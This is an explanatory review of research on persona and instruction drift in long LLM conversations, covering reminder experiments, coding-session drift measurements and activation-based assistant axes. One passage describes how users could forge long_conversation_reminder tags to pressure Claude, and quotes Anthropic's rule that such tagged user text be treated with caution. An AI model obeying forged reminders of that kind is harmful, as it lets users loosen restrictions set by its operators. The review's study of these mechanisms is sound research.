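D = sum over all possible tokens of q × log(q ÷ p)

Here q is the probability that the test model assigns to a token, and p is the probability that GPT-4.1 assigns to it. Suppose the next word can only be "refund" or "exchange". If the test model assigns these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and GPT-4.1 assigns them 0.4 and 0.6, then D is 0.33. D is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it has no upper limit.

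Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to represent a customer who keeps to the goal. They didn't treat its replies as the correct ones, so they also had another OpenAI model, o1, rate every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile, the goal and the conversation.

In the other test, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It had to use exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, first for a slightly more conversational style and then for a personal anecdote. In one example with a limit of 130 words, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 118 words at the first turn, then 170 and 160 at the next two. After a reminder of the rules at turn 4, it wrote 125.

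### The equilibrium model

Dongre and colleagues describe drift with a recurrence, a rule that gives each turn's divergence from the one before:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

The term g is the model's systematic tendency to move up or down from its current level. The term η is random variation of at most ε in either direction, and δ is the reduction a reminder causes. On turns without a reminder, δ is zero.

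If drift only accumulated, g would stay positive and the divergence would keep rising. The researchers propose that g turns negative when the divergence is high, which they call a restoring force. There is then an equilibrium, D*, at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they fit a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

Setting the change to zero gives the equilibrium, D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders (a = 29.202, b = −1.432) and 17.6 with them (a = 42.927, b = −2.444). Dongre and colleagues present this fall as evidence that reminders lower the level at which drift settles. These values match the scale of the rewriting test, where reminders came at turns 3 and 6. In τ-bench, where they came at turns 4 and 7, average divergence was between 5 and 7.

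The slope b determines what happens to a divergence that is away from the equilibrium. With noise and reminders left out, the fitted line can be rearranged as:

D(t+1) − D* = (1 + b) × (D(t) − D*)

Each turn therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 + b, where b is the slope. With a slope of −0.3, 70% of the distance remains after each turn, so the divergence returns to the equilibrium gradually. With a slope of −1, it returns in one turn. Between −1 and −2 it overshoots but still settles, and below −2 it overshoots by more each time and never settles.

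| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.049 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.007 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.432 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.444 | 17.6 |

The reported fall to 17.6 comes from the only line in the table with a slope below −2. On that line, a divergence one point above 17.6 would move to 1.4 points below it at the next turn, then 2.1 points above it, so the fitted process would not settle at 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated equilibrium rose slightly with reminders. The GPT-4.1 rows compare the model with itself, so they mainly show how noisy the measurement is.

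### A negative slope without a restoring force

Random variation around a fixed average also produces the negative slope that Dongre and colleagues take as a sign of a restoring force. After a fair die lands on six, the next roll is lower by 2.5 on average, and after a one it is higher by 2.5. This happens without anything pulling the die back towards 3.5, because each roll is independent and averages 3.5 whatever the previous roll was.

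The same calculation applies to divergence. If each turn's value varied independently around an average m, the expected change from D(t) would be m − D(t). The fitted line would then have a = m and b = −1, and the "equilibrium" −a/b would be the average. Four of the six published slopes are between −0.95 and −1.25.

The other statistics don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Dongre and colleagues cite rank correlations below −0.7 between the divergence and its next change, but independent noise from a normal distribution would also give about −0.7. Two of the six published correlations are weaker, at −0.32 and −0.54. The line would explain about half of the variance in the changes if the divergence were independent noise, and the published lines explain 28% to 72%.

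The runs are also short. An eight-turn conversation has only seven changes between turns, and each published correlation is a value that seven data points can produce. In a series that short, even a random walk tends to have a negative fitted slope.

The noise explanation still fits the researchers' main observation that divergence did not keep growing. But if divergence varies around the same average from the first turn on, the test model has differed from GPT-4.1 by about the same amount throughout, as two different models would, rather than drifting and then settling. The τ-bench results are compatible with this. Without reminders, divergence stayed in a narrow band, and o1's ratings stayed level or improved slightly as the conversation went on.

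A better test for a restoring force would be to push the divergence well away from its usual level and count the turns it takes to come back. Independent noise could not explain a return that took several turns.

### How long a reminder should work

A reminder is a downward push of this kind. Under the recurrence, a reminder at turn 4 lowers the divergence once, and the resulting gap is then multiplied by 1 + b each turn. With a slope b near −1, almost none of the gap should remain by the next turn.

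A lasting change needs a reminder at every turn. If δ is the same each time, the new equilibrium is:

D* with reminders = −a/b − δ/|b|

Two reminders in a conversation can't hold the divergence at this lower level, and Dongre and colleagues' own recurrence predicts only two temporary dips. The τ-bench results partly followed this pattern. Divergence dropped immediately after the reminders for most models, but in some cases drift resumed in later turns. Dongre and colleagues attribute the renewed drift to some models being more prone to lose context or reinterpret the goal, but their recurrence predicts it without any such difference between models.

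The paper also states a limit on how far the divergence can be from the equilibrium after t turns:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t × |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄) ÷ (1 − λ)

In this formula, λ is a number between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The left side is a distance, so it can't be negative. But when the reminders are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative and the term before it shrinks towards zero. With λ = 0.5, a starting distance of 4, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the right side is already −1 after two turns.

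The bound therefore fails in the case the researchers use it to explain, where strong reminders reduce the divergence. It wrongly subtracts the reminder from the distance between the divergence and its old equilibrium. A strong reminder can push the divergence below that equilibrium, which increases the distance. The researchers call the bound illustrative, and the prediction that constant reminders lower the equilibrium doesn't depend on it.

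### What the reminders changed in τ-bench

The simple averages from τ-bench are better evidence for reminders than the fitted lines.

| Model | Divergence, without and with reminders | Rating by o1 (1 to 5), without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83, 5.39 | 2.84, 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82, 6.38 | 2.86, 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88, 6.07 | 2.69, 3.42 |

With reminders, divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the ratings rose by about half a point or more for all three models. These averages cover every turn, including those before the first reminder, so the effect on later turns may have been larger. The averages also don't show how long the effect lasted, because one very good reply after each reminder could raise the average rating as much as a small improvement that continued to the end.

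The sizes of the changes are uncertain too. In another comparison in the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B's divergence is 0.42 without reminders and 0.29 with them, a much lower level and a much larger relative fall. The paper also reports GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05 in the text but 1.8 in the fitted line without reminders.

### Simulated students

The experiment by Leins and colleagues, in which models played students with ADHD, is a better test of reminders because the persona faded a great deal without them.

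Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations, 25 for each combination of six conditions, four models and two strengths of the persona. The student has symptoms "often" in the stronger version and "sometimes" in the moderate one. DeepSeek V4 Flash played the friend, who asked short, open questions about lectures, group work and homework and didn't bring up stories of its own. The student wrote 14 of the 28 turns in each conversation. The judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 after every four turns, so each rating covered two of the student's replies.

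The researchers compared three kinds of reminder:

- The short reminder consists of two fixed sentences, beginning with "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt."
- Reinjection repeats the complete persona description word for word.
- The behaviour-specific instruction is new each time. A separate model compares the latest rating of every symptom with its first rating, reads the last four messages and writes two to four sentences on what the student should show more or less of.

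The program inserted each of the three reminders just before a single reply by the student model and removed it after that reply. The friend never saw it, and the only trace left in the conversation was whatever the student had written in response.

In the fixed schedule, the reminders came after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In the adaptive schedule, a reminder could come after any rating from the second to the sixth if the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from the first rating.

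| Reminder | Schedule | First rating | Last rating | Points lost per rating after the second | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | None |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
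| Behaviour-specific | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

The percentages in the last column cover only the decline after the second rating, because no reminder came earlier. With behaviour-specific instructions, the students lost 7.7 points in total but only about 1.6 after the second rating, so most of the loss happened before the first instruction. The last rating was 71% of the first, compared with 28% without reminders and about 50% with reinjection.

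Giving reminders only after signs of drift did not clearly work better than giving them on a fixed schedule. The difference was not significant, and the adaptive schedule used more reminders, with a median of five short reminders or four reinjections per conversation, while the fixed schedule always used three. Leins and colleagues point out that an adaptive schedule reacts only after the persona has slipped, whereas a fixed one can act before that. Their threshold for drift was also low enough that most ratings crossed it, so the result may not apply to a more selective trigger.

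Reinjection did slightly better than the short reminder overall. The short reminder slowed the decline of the strong persona but had no significant effect on the moderate one on either schedule. A general reminder may be enough to bring back a vivid character but give too little guidance for a subtle one. This is only a hypothesis, because the two kinds of reminder did not differ significantly within either strength of persona.

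### What was left after a reminder disappeared

Because the program removed each reminder after one reply, results from the fixed schedule show what happens when a reminder's influence ends. Ratings fell mainly across intervals without a reminder. With reinjection, the average rose by 0.82 points across intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.19 across those that did not. With the short reminder, it fell by 0.55 points across intervals that contained a reminder and by 4.77 across the others.

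The difference between those intervals exaggerates the effect of reinjection, because the first interval never contained a reminder and was also when the persona faded fastest, by about 8 points in conversations without reminders. If reinjection conversations began with the same drop, they lost about 3.8 points in each of the two later intervals without a reminder. Conversations without any reminders lost less, 2.39 points per rating, which would make sense if part of the gain from a reminder disappeared when the reminder did.

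In a follow-up, Leins and colleagues ran 200 more conversations for each of the two fixed texts, with a reminder after every rating from the second to the sixth. This let them compare the two schedules at the sixth rating, when students on the denser schedule had just had a reminder and those on the standard schedule had not. The denser schedule was ahead by 4.59 points with reinjection (95% interval 2.94 to 6.21) and by 3.43 points with the short reminder.

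At the seventh and last rating, students on both schedules had just had a reminder. With reinjection, the averages were close, at 13.55 on the denser schedule and 13.22 on the standard one, even though the denser schedule had included two more reminders. The extra reinjections had helped at the time but had almost no lasting effect. With the short reminder, the final difference was 1.25 points. The researchers generated the two schedules in separate runs and did not test these differences for significance, but the pattern suggests that the effect of a reinjection wears off within a few turns.

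On the fixed schedule, the last reminder came just before the final four turns, so the last ratings in the table, 13.2 and 10.9, were taken soon after it had strengthened the persona. Ratings taken a few turns later would probably have shown a weaker persona.

The effect of the reminders faded even though the replies they produced stayed in the conversation. Robinette and colleagues found that a model's own compliant replies strongly encouraged it to keep complying. In the fixed schedule, though, only three of the student's 14 replies came directly after a reminder, and the replies between them were examples of a student with fewer symptoms. The effect might last longer if the reminder stayed in the context, but Leins and colleagues did not test this.

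### Why specific instructions worked better

Kruthof and others found that models can restate an instruction while breaking it. The effect of the short reminder is consistent with this. The reminder contains no information about the persona, but it slowed the decline and restored some of the behaviour by pointing to the full description already in the system prompt.

Repeating the full description just before the reply removed little more than a third of the decline, which suggests that the description's distance in the conversation was not the only problem. The behaviour-specific instruction did much better. Leins and colleagues suggest that drift may partly be a failure to work out how the persona would act in the current situation. For example, a student describing a group project has to be distracted by something in particular, and the instruction could specify what.

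The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the behaviour-specific condition differed from the others in several ways at once. It used a second model, recent conversation, measured scores and fresh wording. It also had no version with a fixed schedule.

Its advantage may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. The model that wrote the instructions saw the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to rate the result. A student told to fidget more will score higher on fidgeting, whether or not the portrayal as a whole has become more faithful. In addition, the target was the student's own first rating, so a model that overplayed the persona at the start would have received instructions to keep overplaying it.

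The judges agreed closely, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they were the same four models that played the students, and no human rated the conversations. A shared habit, such as overlooking subtle inattention, would raise their agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

### A plateau in one study and a decline in the other

Dongre and colleagues found a stable level within about ten turns, but the persona that Leins and colleagues measured was still fading at turn 28, with or without reminders. Leins and colleagues give two reasons why these results need not conflict.

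One possible explanation is that the studies measured different things. Dongre and colleagues compared a model with an outside reference at each turn, while Leins and colleagues compared a student with the same student at the start of the conversation. Another is that the tasks differed in how often the goal came up again. A service agent keeps asking the customer about the order or the flight, and each question is a reminder of what the customer wants. The friend in the school conversation asks about lectures and homework but never mentions ADHD. Leins and colleagues did not test this second explanation, but it could be tested by having the friend occasionally ask whether the student had trouble concentrating.

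Using GPT-4.1 as the reference could also hide drift, because it received the same conversation as the test model, including the test model's earlier replies. If that text pulled both models away from the goal by similar amounts, the divergence between them would stay flat. GPT-4.1 also received the original goal, which should have limited this effect, but flat divergence still shows only that the two models stayed equally far apart.

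The students' decline must also level off eventually, because the rating can't go below zero. It was already slower after the second rating than before it. Leins and colleagues say that longer conversations might reveal a stable level. For a persona, a plateau isn't necessarily good news, because the stable level could be the default assistant's own score, which would mean that nothing of the persona was left.

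### Reminders in deployed products

Anthropic uses reminders in its own chat apps. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a page of published system prompts, includes a November 2025 version with the warning that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". For this reason, a set of reminders may appear at the end of the user's message, inside a long_conversation_reminder tag. In January 2026, Anthropic removed the remark about forgetting and wrote that the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions.

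The practice has continued with newer models. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, the reminder "helps Claude keep its instructions over long conversations", and Claude is to follow it when it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The passage doesn't include the reminder's text, the conversation length that triggers it, or any figures for how well it works. It also doesn't make clear whether the reminder stays in the context afterwards. The prompt is good evidence that Anthropic considers drift enough of a problem to act on, but it doesn't show how much drift the reminder prevents.

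If reminders appear inside the user's message, users could easily type the same tags and pressure the model with a false reminder. Anthropic therefore tells Claude in the prompt to be cautious about tagged text in the user's turn and explains that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions.

OpenAI has recommended reminders to developers for a narrower purpose. *FYI*, a post on its developer forum, quotes the company's prompting guide for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. According to the guide, GPT-5 sometimes stopped following instructions about Markdown, a formatting language, as a conversation went on, and OpenAI got consistent results by repeating the instruction every three to five user messages. The students on the fixed schedule had a reminder about as often, once every four of their replies, but continued to drift. A formatting rule is probably easier to restore than a personality,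 because the model only has to apply the rule, while it has to work out what a personality means in a new situation.

Newer OpenAI models let developers keep an instruction close to every reply. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the company's API now adds the contents of its "instructions" field after the conversation rather than before it, as with earlier models. The company advises developers to use this field for guidance specific to the current request and to put lasting instructions at the start of the conversation. OpenAI doesn't present the change as a remedy for drift, but the field would suit a reminder meant for a single reply.

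Inserting a reminder into the conversation and deleting it later, as Leins and colleagues did, has become less practical with some models. If a developer edits earlier turns, GPT-6.2 loses access to its saved reasoning from those turns, and OpenAI warns that the quality of its answers can decline. Anthropic warns in a help article that a security measure may require changes to software that rewrites earlier turns, including by injecting system reminders. The measure makes it harder for others to extract Claude's reasoning and train their own models on it.

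Reminders in products also complicate research on persistence. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses others that it does not publish. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the developer API. Suppose a researcher persuades Claude of a view in the consumer app, chats about holidays for a long time, and then finds that Claude no longer holds it. The view may have faded during the unrelated turns, or a reminder that the researcher never saw may have brought Claude back to its instructions.

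## Persona drift in long coding sessions

Hidden reminders are less of a problem in *ContextEcho*, because it sends saved transcripts to models through developer interfaces instead of using a consumer app. The paper studies how the default assistant's own manner fades, rather than how an assigned persona does. For example, a model that would normally say it has no favourite programming language may start to name one over hours of programming work.

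Nobody in these sessions is trying to change the model's manner, so the researchers have no persuasive pressure to remove. Instead, they examine what happens when they announce a change of topic, when software summarises the old context, and when they insert a short corrective exchange.

The first version, from May 2026, used three sessions recorded with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A later revision uses 57 sessions from 29 people, and some of those sessions were recorded with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

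### Questions put to a copy of the session

The main session has 9,643 messages, most of them steps in which the model used tools. The researchers cut the transcript at 12 points, from message 100 to message 8,800. For each cut, they gave a model a copy of the session up to that point and added a message that began "Set the coding task aside for a moment" and announced one brief, unrelated question. They recorded the answer and discarded the copy, much as Dutta and colleagues did with their saved conversations.

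The 25 questions include "Are we friends?" and "What did you do yesterday?", but the main results use only the five about coding, such as what the model's favourite programming language is and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 to 3 without seeing the text before the question. An answer gets a 3 if it fully keeps to an assistant's manner, typically by saying that the model has no personal preferences, and a 0 if it makes a first-person claim without hedging. About halfway through the session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a 0 for choosing Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

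As a control, the researchers also asked the questions after filler text of the same length. The drift gap compares the two:

drift gap = average score after filler text − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. A negative gap means the model sounded more like an assistant after the session than after filler.

In the main runs, each copy contained a window of about 30,000 characters, or roughly 7,500 tokens, so the models did not read thousands of messages.

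### Results for 23 models and some newer ones

In the first study, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30, all in the direction of drift. These 17 came from nine of the ten organisations tested. The table shows eight of the 23 models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | +0.72 |
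| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Opus 4.1's small gap is weak evidence that it resists drift. It scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already stating preferences freely and its score had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of a model whose manner stayed the same.

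The main session's replies came from Sonnet 4.5, and the other 22 models received them in context as their own earlier replies. Some of the drift in those models could therefore be imitation of Sonnet 4.5's style. In normal use, GPT-5-mini would have its own replies in context, which might affect it less.

The effect also appeared outside programming. Sonnet 4.5 had gaps of 0.37 and 0.62 in two further sessions, one spent writing a manuscript and the other working on documents. The researchers also asked factual questions, such as the capital of France, and found a gap of zero in 21 of 22 models. That test is easy to pass, because such questions give a model no reason to mention its preferences.

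For the revision, the researchers tested newer models on ten sessions, adding the last three in September 2026:

| Model | Average drift gap |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.16 |
| GPT-6 | +0.01 |

Opus 5 has the largest gap in either table, so drift has not simply disappeared as models improved. Its 95% interval is 1.07 to 1.32, and the gap was positive in all ten sessions. GPT-6's interval is −0.05 to 0.06. A model that always hedges and one that never hedges would both have a gap near zero, so such a gap does not show which manner a model kept.

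### Disagreement between judges

The size of the drift depends on which model scores the answers. Across the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. With five different judges, the gap ranged from −0.116 (a GPT model) to 0.166 (Sonnet 4.6), and the consensus of all five was 0.037. Combining only the Sonnet and GPT judges gave a gap of 0.025, with an interval that included zero.

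Larger gaps are more reliable. Haiku 4.5's gap, based on 250 answers, was 0.90 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 0.82 with GPT-5. An earlier check with only five answers per condition gave +0.80 and −0.20, partly because some of GPT-5's judgments were cut short. The models ranked in much the same order under either judge. Opus 5's drift is therefore probably real, even though only Sonnet 4.6 scored it. Fable 5.1's gap is less certain because it is about the size of Sonnet 5's, which nearly vanished in the consensus.

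To check the scores without a judge, the researchers counted features of the wording, such as hedging phrases and paragraph breaks. Answers that the judge had marked as drifted also tended to differ from the others on these counts. This is evidence that the manner of the answers changed, but it cannot show how large the change is on the judge's scale.

The choice of comparison text makes an even bigger difference. Across the 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.200 against meaningless placeholder text and 0.684 against an empty context. If both figures cover the same answers, the model would have lost about 0.48 of the 0.684 points after any text of that length. Most of the movement away from how the model behaves in a new conversation would then have little to do with coding, and the drift gap is designed to exclude that part.

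### Announcing a new topic

Each question follows an announcement that the coding task is paused. If drift were only a way of talking suited to the task, the announcement might have ended it.

The announcement was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. Late in the main session, the model averaged 0.66 with the announcement and 0.92 without it, compared with 2.10 after filler without the announcement. Most of the difference between 0.66 and 0.92 came from the question about a favourite programming language, where the announcement lowered the score from 1.20 to 0.30. A user who pauses work to ask a brief, unrelated question may seem to be inviting a more personal answer.

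The other 20 questions test a change of topic better than the five main ones, which are still about coding. In six models that drifted, questions about the relationship between user and model, such as "Are we friends?", had an average gap of 0.63, close to the 0.61 for the coding questions. Questions about preferences, such as music and books, had a gap of 0.42, and questions such as "What is your name?" had almost none, at 0.09. The change in manner therefore carried over to subjects unrelated to the work.

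All of these questions came immediately after the sentence announcing a change of subject. That sentence did not restore the default manner, but ten turns of planning a holiday might do so.

### Drift without a slow build-up

To find out when drift begins, the researchers tested four Claude models at points closer to the start of the main session:

| Messages into the session | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
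|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Of the first three models, Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after one message and the other two by message 25. None drifted much further over the next thousand messages or more. The intervals for these models extend about 0.4 in each direction, so most of the changes after message 25 could be noise.

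The 57 sessions show the same pattern. The average gap ranged from −0.13 to 0.36 across sessions, but no session had a clear trend. The gap shrank by an average of 0.041 from the first third of a session to the last.

This fits poorly with attention decay, because gradual dilution should make drift grow throughout a session. The fixed window weakens the comparison, though, because a model questioned at message 8,800 read about as much text as one questioned at message 1,300. A separate check gives better evidence because the models read the untruncated session. The gap changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.18.

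Drift seems to depend more on the kind of text in a model's context than on the history of the session. Shuffling a real session, or replacing it with an unrelated one, changed the average score by less than 0.02. A model can drift without having followed the work from the start, as long as its context contains some text of this kind.

Attention decay could still explain why assigned personas fade, because those personas depend on text in the system prompt, whereas the model's default manner comes from training.

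### Summarising the old context

Coding agents often produce more text than a model can read at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, compaction. When the context is nearly full, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Compaction is a partial deletion, like the neutral summary that restored most of Shnaidman's models, so it might also restore the model's default manner.

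Compaction did not reliably reverse persona drift in *ContextEcho*. *ContextEcho* compared the drift gap before and after each of five compactions in the main session, using four Claude models. In these 20 comparisons, the gap grew about as often as it shrank, and no model returned to its default manner after all five. Across 169 compactions in the larger set of sessions, the gap fell by an average of 0.03.

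The interval for that average runs from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. If the average gap before compaction was close to the overall 0.165, the interval rules out a complete reset, which would have lowered the gap by about that much, but not a partial reset of up to 45%. These figures come from Sonnet 4.6's scores, so it is also uncertain whether there was a gap at all.

Compaction could have briefly restored Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 to their default manner before new coding work changed it again. In the main session, the researchers asked the later question 100 messages after each compaction, and both models had drifted within 25 messages of the start. Asking the question immediately after the summary, before any new work, would show whether this happens.

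The results with shuffled and unrelated sessions make the lack of a lasting reset less surprising. A summary of coding work followed by more coding work is the same kind of text as the session before it. Shnaidman's summary differed because it left out the specific claim that had influenced the model.

Explicit rules are more easily lost. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: they could not copy the original, use the internet, or base their version on the original code. On average, the first summary of the conversation left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth, about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries left out instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agents could recover much of the other lost information by rereading their files, but the rules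 existed only in the conversation.

Compaction can delete the instruction meant to govern the model while leaving the model's changed manner in place, which is close to the worst combination for a developer.

### A short exchange that lasted

The researchers' most effective correction was an "anchor", a four-message exchange of about 78 tokens inserted between the session and the question. It consists of a one-sentence reminder of the model's identity and an example of a reply in a strict format, using a terminal command.

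With the anchor in place, scores on the coding questions rose close to the maximum of 3 for nearly all of the 23 models, and the models that had drifted most gained the most.

The effect also showed no decay over 20 further turns in one test and over about 100 messages in another. Restating the session's goal worked less well because its effect faded.

A 30,000-character window contains about 7,500 tokens, so the anchor makes up only about 1% of it. Sonnet 4.6 first drifted within 25 messages, so 100 messages should have been enough for it to drift again if only the amount of surrounding text mattered. The anchor's lasting effect is therefore further evidence against simple dilution. The restated goal's effect faded, which shows that corrective text does not always last this well and that its content matters.

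### Placebos and the partly generic reset

Besides reminding the model of its identity, the anchor interrupts the coding work, puts fresh text just before the question and shows the model replying briefly. To separate these effects, the researchers also inserted placebo exchanges without the persona content.

| Text inserted before the question | Average score, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo exchanges | 1.90 to 2.16 |
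| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Repeated instruction | 2.99 |

The placebo exchanges, which did not mention the model's identity, raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62 points, or 26% to 45% of the anchor's 1.37-point effect. This suggests that almost any short, orderly exchange after the session would produce part of the reset.

In this respect the placebos resemble neutral turns. They are *ContextEcho*'s closest test of what happens when a conversation actually moves on, and they suggest that the default manner partly returns. An announcement did not have this effect, perhaps because it leaves the coding replies as the latest examples of how the model talks. Robinette and colleagues found that a model's recent replies can matter more than many earlier ones.

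The repeated instruction scored slightly higher than the anchor, so the anchor has no clear advantage over repetition. But the second copy always came right next to the question, so the repeated instruction's score of 2.99 shows how well it works when fresh and is not evidence that its effect lasts.

The reset looks entirely generic on a formatting task in which the researchers asked for a single terminal command with no introduction. Late in the main session, Sonnet 4.6's replies to this request were 13.8 times as long as its replies after filler. When the required output was one word or an exact piece of code, the session had no effect on length. The anchor restored short replies, but in a test on Sonnet 5, any fresh four-message exchange in a disciplined format did too. The anchor's example shows almost exactly the behaviour this task requires, so its success here is weak evidence about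 the persona.

### Restoring a persona or ordering an answer

The anchor's effect beyond that of the placebos could have two explanations. The anchor might restore the default assistant, which gives hedged answers, or it might act as an instruction to hedge, whatever the model's default is. Reminding the model that it is an assistant comes close to telling it how to answer when asked whether it gets tired.

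The two explanations predict different results for models that don't hedge by default. If models return to their usual manner after a long text, Sonnet 4.5 would move to about 1.5, since it averaged 1.47 after filler, and Opus 4.1 would stay at about 0.9. An instruction to hedge would instead push both models towards 3.

The results favour the instruction as the explanation, because the anchor also raised scores to the maximum in models that had not drifted. The researchers similarly describe the anchor as a general amplifier of compliance rather than a specific remedy for drift. The filler scores are an imperfect baseline because long text itself seems to lower them. It would be better to compare each model's anchored score with its score in an empty context.

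The word "restore" has the same problem. The scale treats a fully hedged answer as the correct default for every model, but some models express preferences more readily than others even without a coding session. For those models, the anchor creates a manner they did not have before.

To test whether the anchor's effect extends beyond such questions, a researcher could measure behaviour that the reminder doesn't mention, such as how often a model volunteers opinions during ordinary work, and compare conversations with and without an earlier anchor. If the anchor restores a whole persona, that rate should also return to its usual level.

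### Why the anchor outlasted the student reminders

The reminders that Leins and colleagues tested wore off within a few turns. The most obvious explanation for the difference from the anchor is that a program deleted each reminder after one reply, while the anchor stayed in the conversation. This suggests that a developer who wants a lasting correction should leave it in the context.

Other differences between the experiments could also explain it. The student reminders had to hold a model in an assigned persona far from its default, while the anchor asks for a manner that models learned in training, which should be easier to keep up. The students also had to show their symptoms without being asked about them, whereas *ContextEcho* questions the model directly. According to earlier work that Leins and colleagues cite, models can keep answering direct questions in persona while their spontaneous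 behaviour drifts. Direct questions might therefore make an anchor seem to last longer than it would in unprompted behaviour.

The scales also differ. The students' 54-point ratings showed even a partial loss of the persona. A model that scores 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 3 has almost no room to improve, and small losses in manner may not change its score.

Swapping the two delivery methods would distinguish between these explanations. If the student persona still faded when the reminder stayed in the conversation, deletion could not be the whole reason. If the anchor still had an effect after a program had deleted it, the model's own later replies would probably be sustaining that effect.

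## Internal persona measurements when the topic changes

Most of the persona experiments so far judged a model's manner by the text it wrote. *The Assistant Axis* measured it inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. After a long talk about grief has moved a model away from its default manner, the user might ask for help with a spreadsheet. The manner of its next reply might depend almost entirely on the new request, or part of the earlier shift might carry over.

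### How the axis is built

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. Traits such as a formal tone often correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

To find a direction for the default assistant, the researchers had each model play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. A judge model picked out the replies that were fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in those replies. They did the same for 1,200 replies in which the model answered as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

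v = average activations of the default assistant − average activations of the characters

With v scaled to a length of 1, the position of a reply on the axis is:

position = average of h · v over the tokens in the reply

Here h is the list of a token's activations, and h · v means multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results. A higher position means the model's activity is more like the default assistant's.

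When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the models more often took on a new identity, and Qwen invented birthplaces and years of work experience. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers in character.

### Conversations on four subjects

The researchers had three other models play users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. For each subject, each of the three models held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model being tested.

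In *The Assistant Axis*, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations, and moved well away from it in emotional and philosophical ones. Llama moved furthest in the philosophical conversations, and Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because some users asked for a particular literary voice. The paper shows these movements only in graphs, without numbers, so readers can't calculate what share of the shift the models retained.

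Some of the difference between topics was there from the start. On a closely related axis, some emotional and philosophical conversations began low instead of declining to that point. Some writing conversations also began low, then moved back towards the assistant end.

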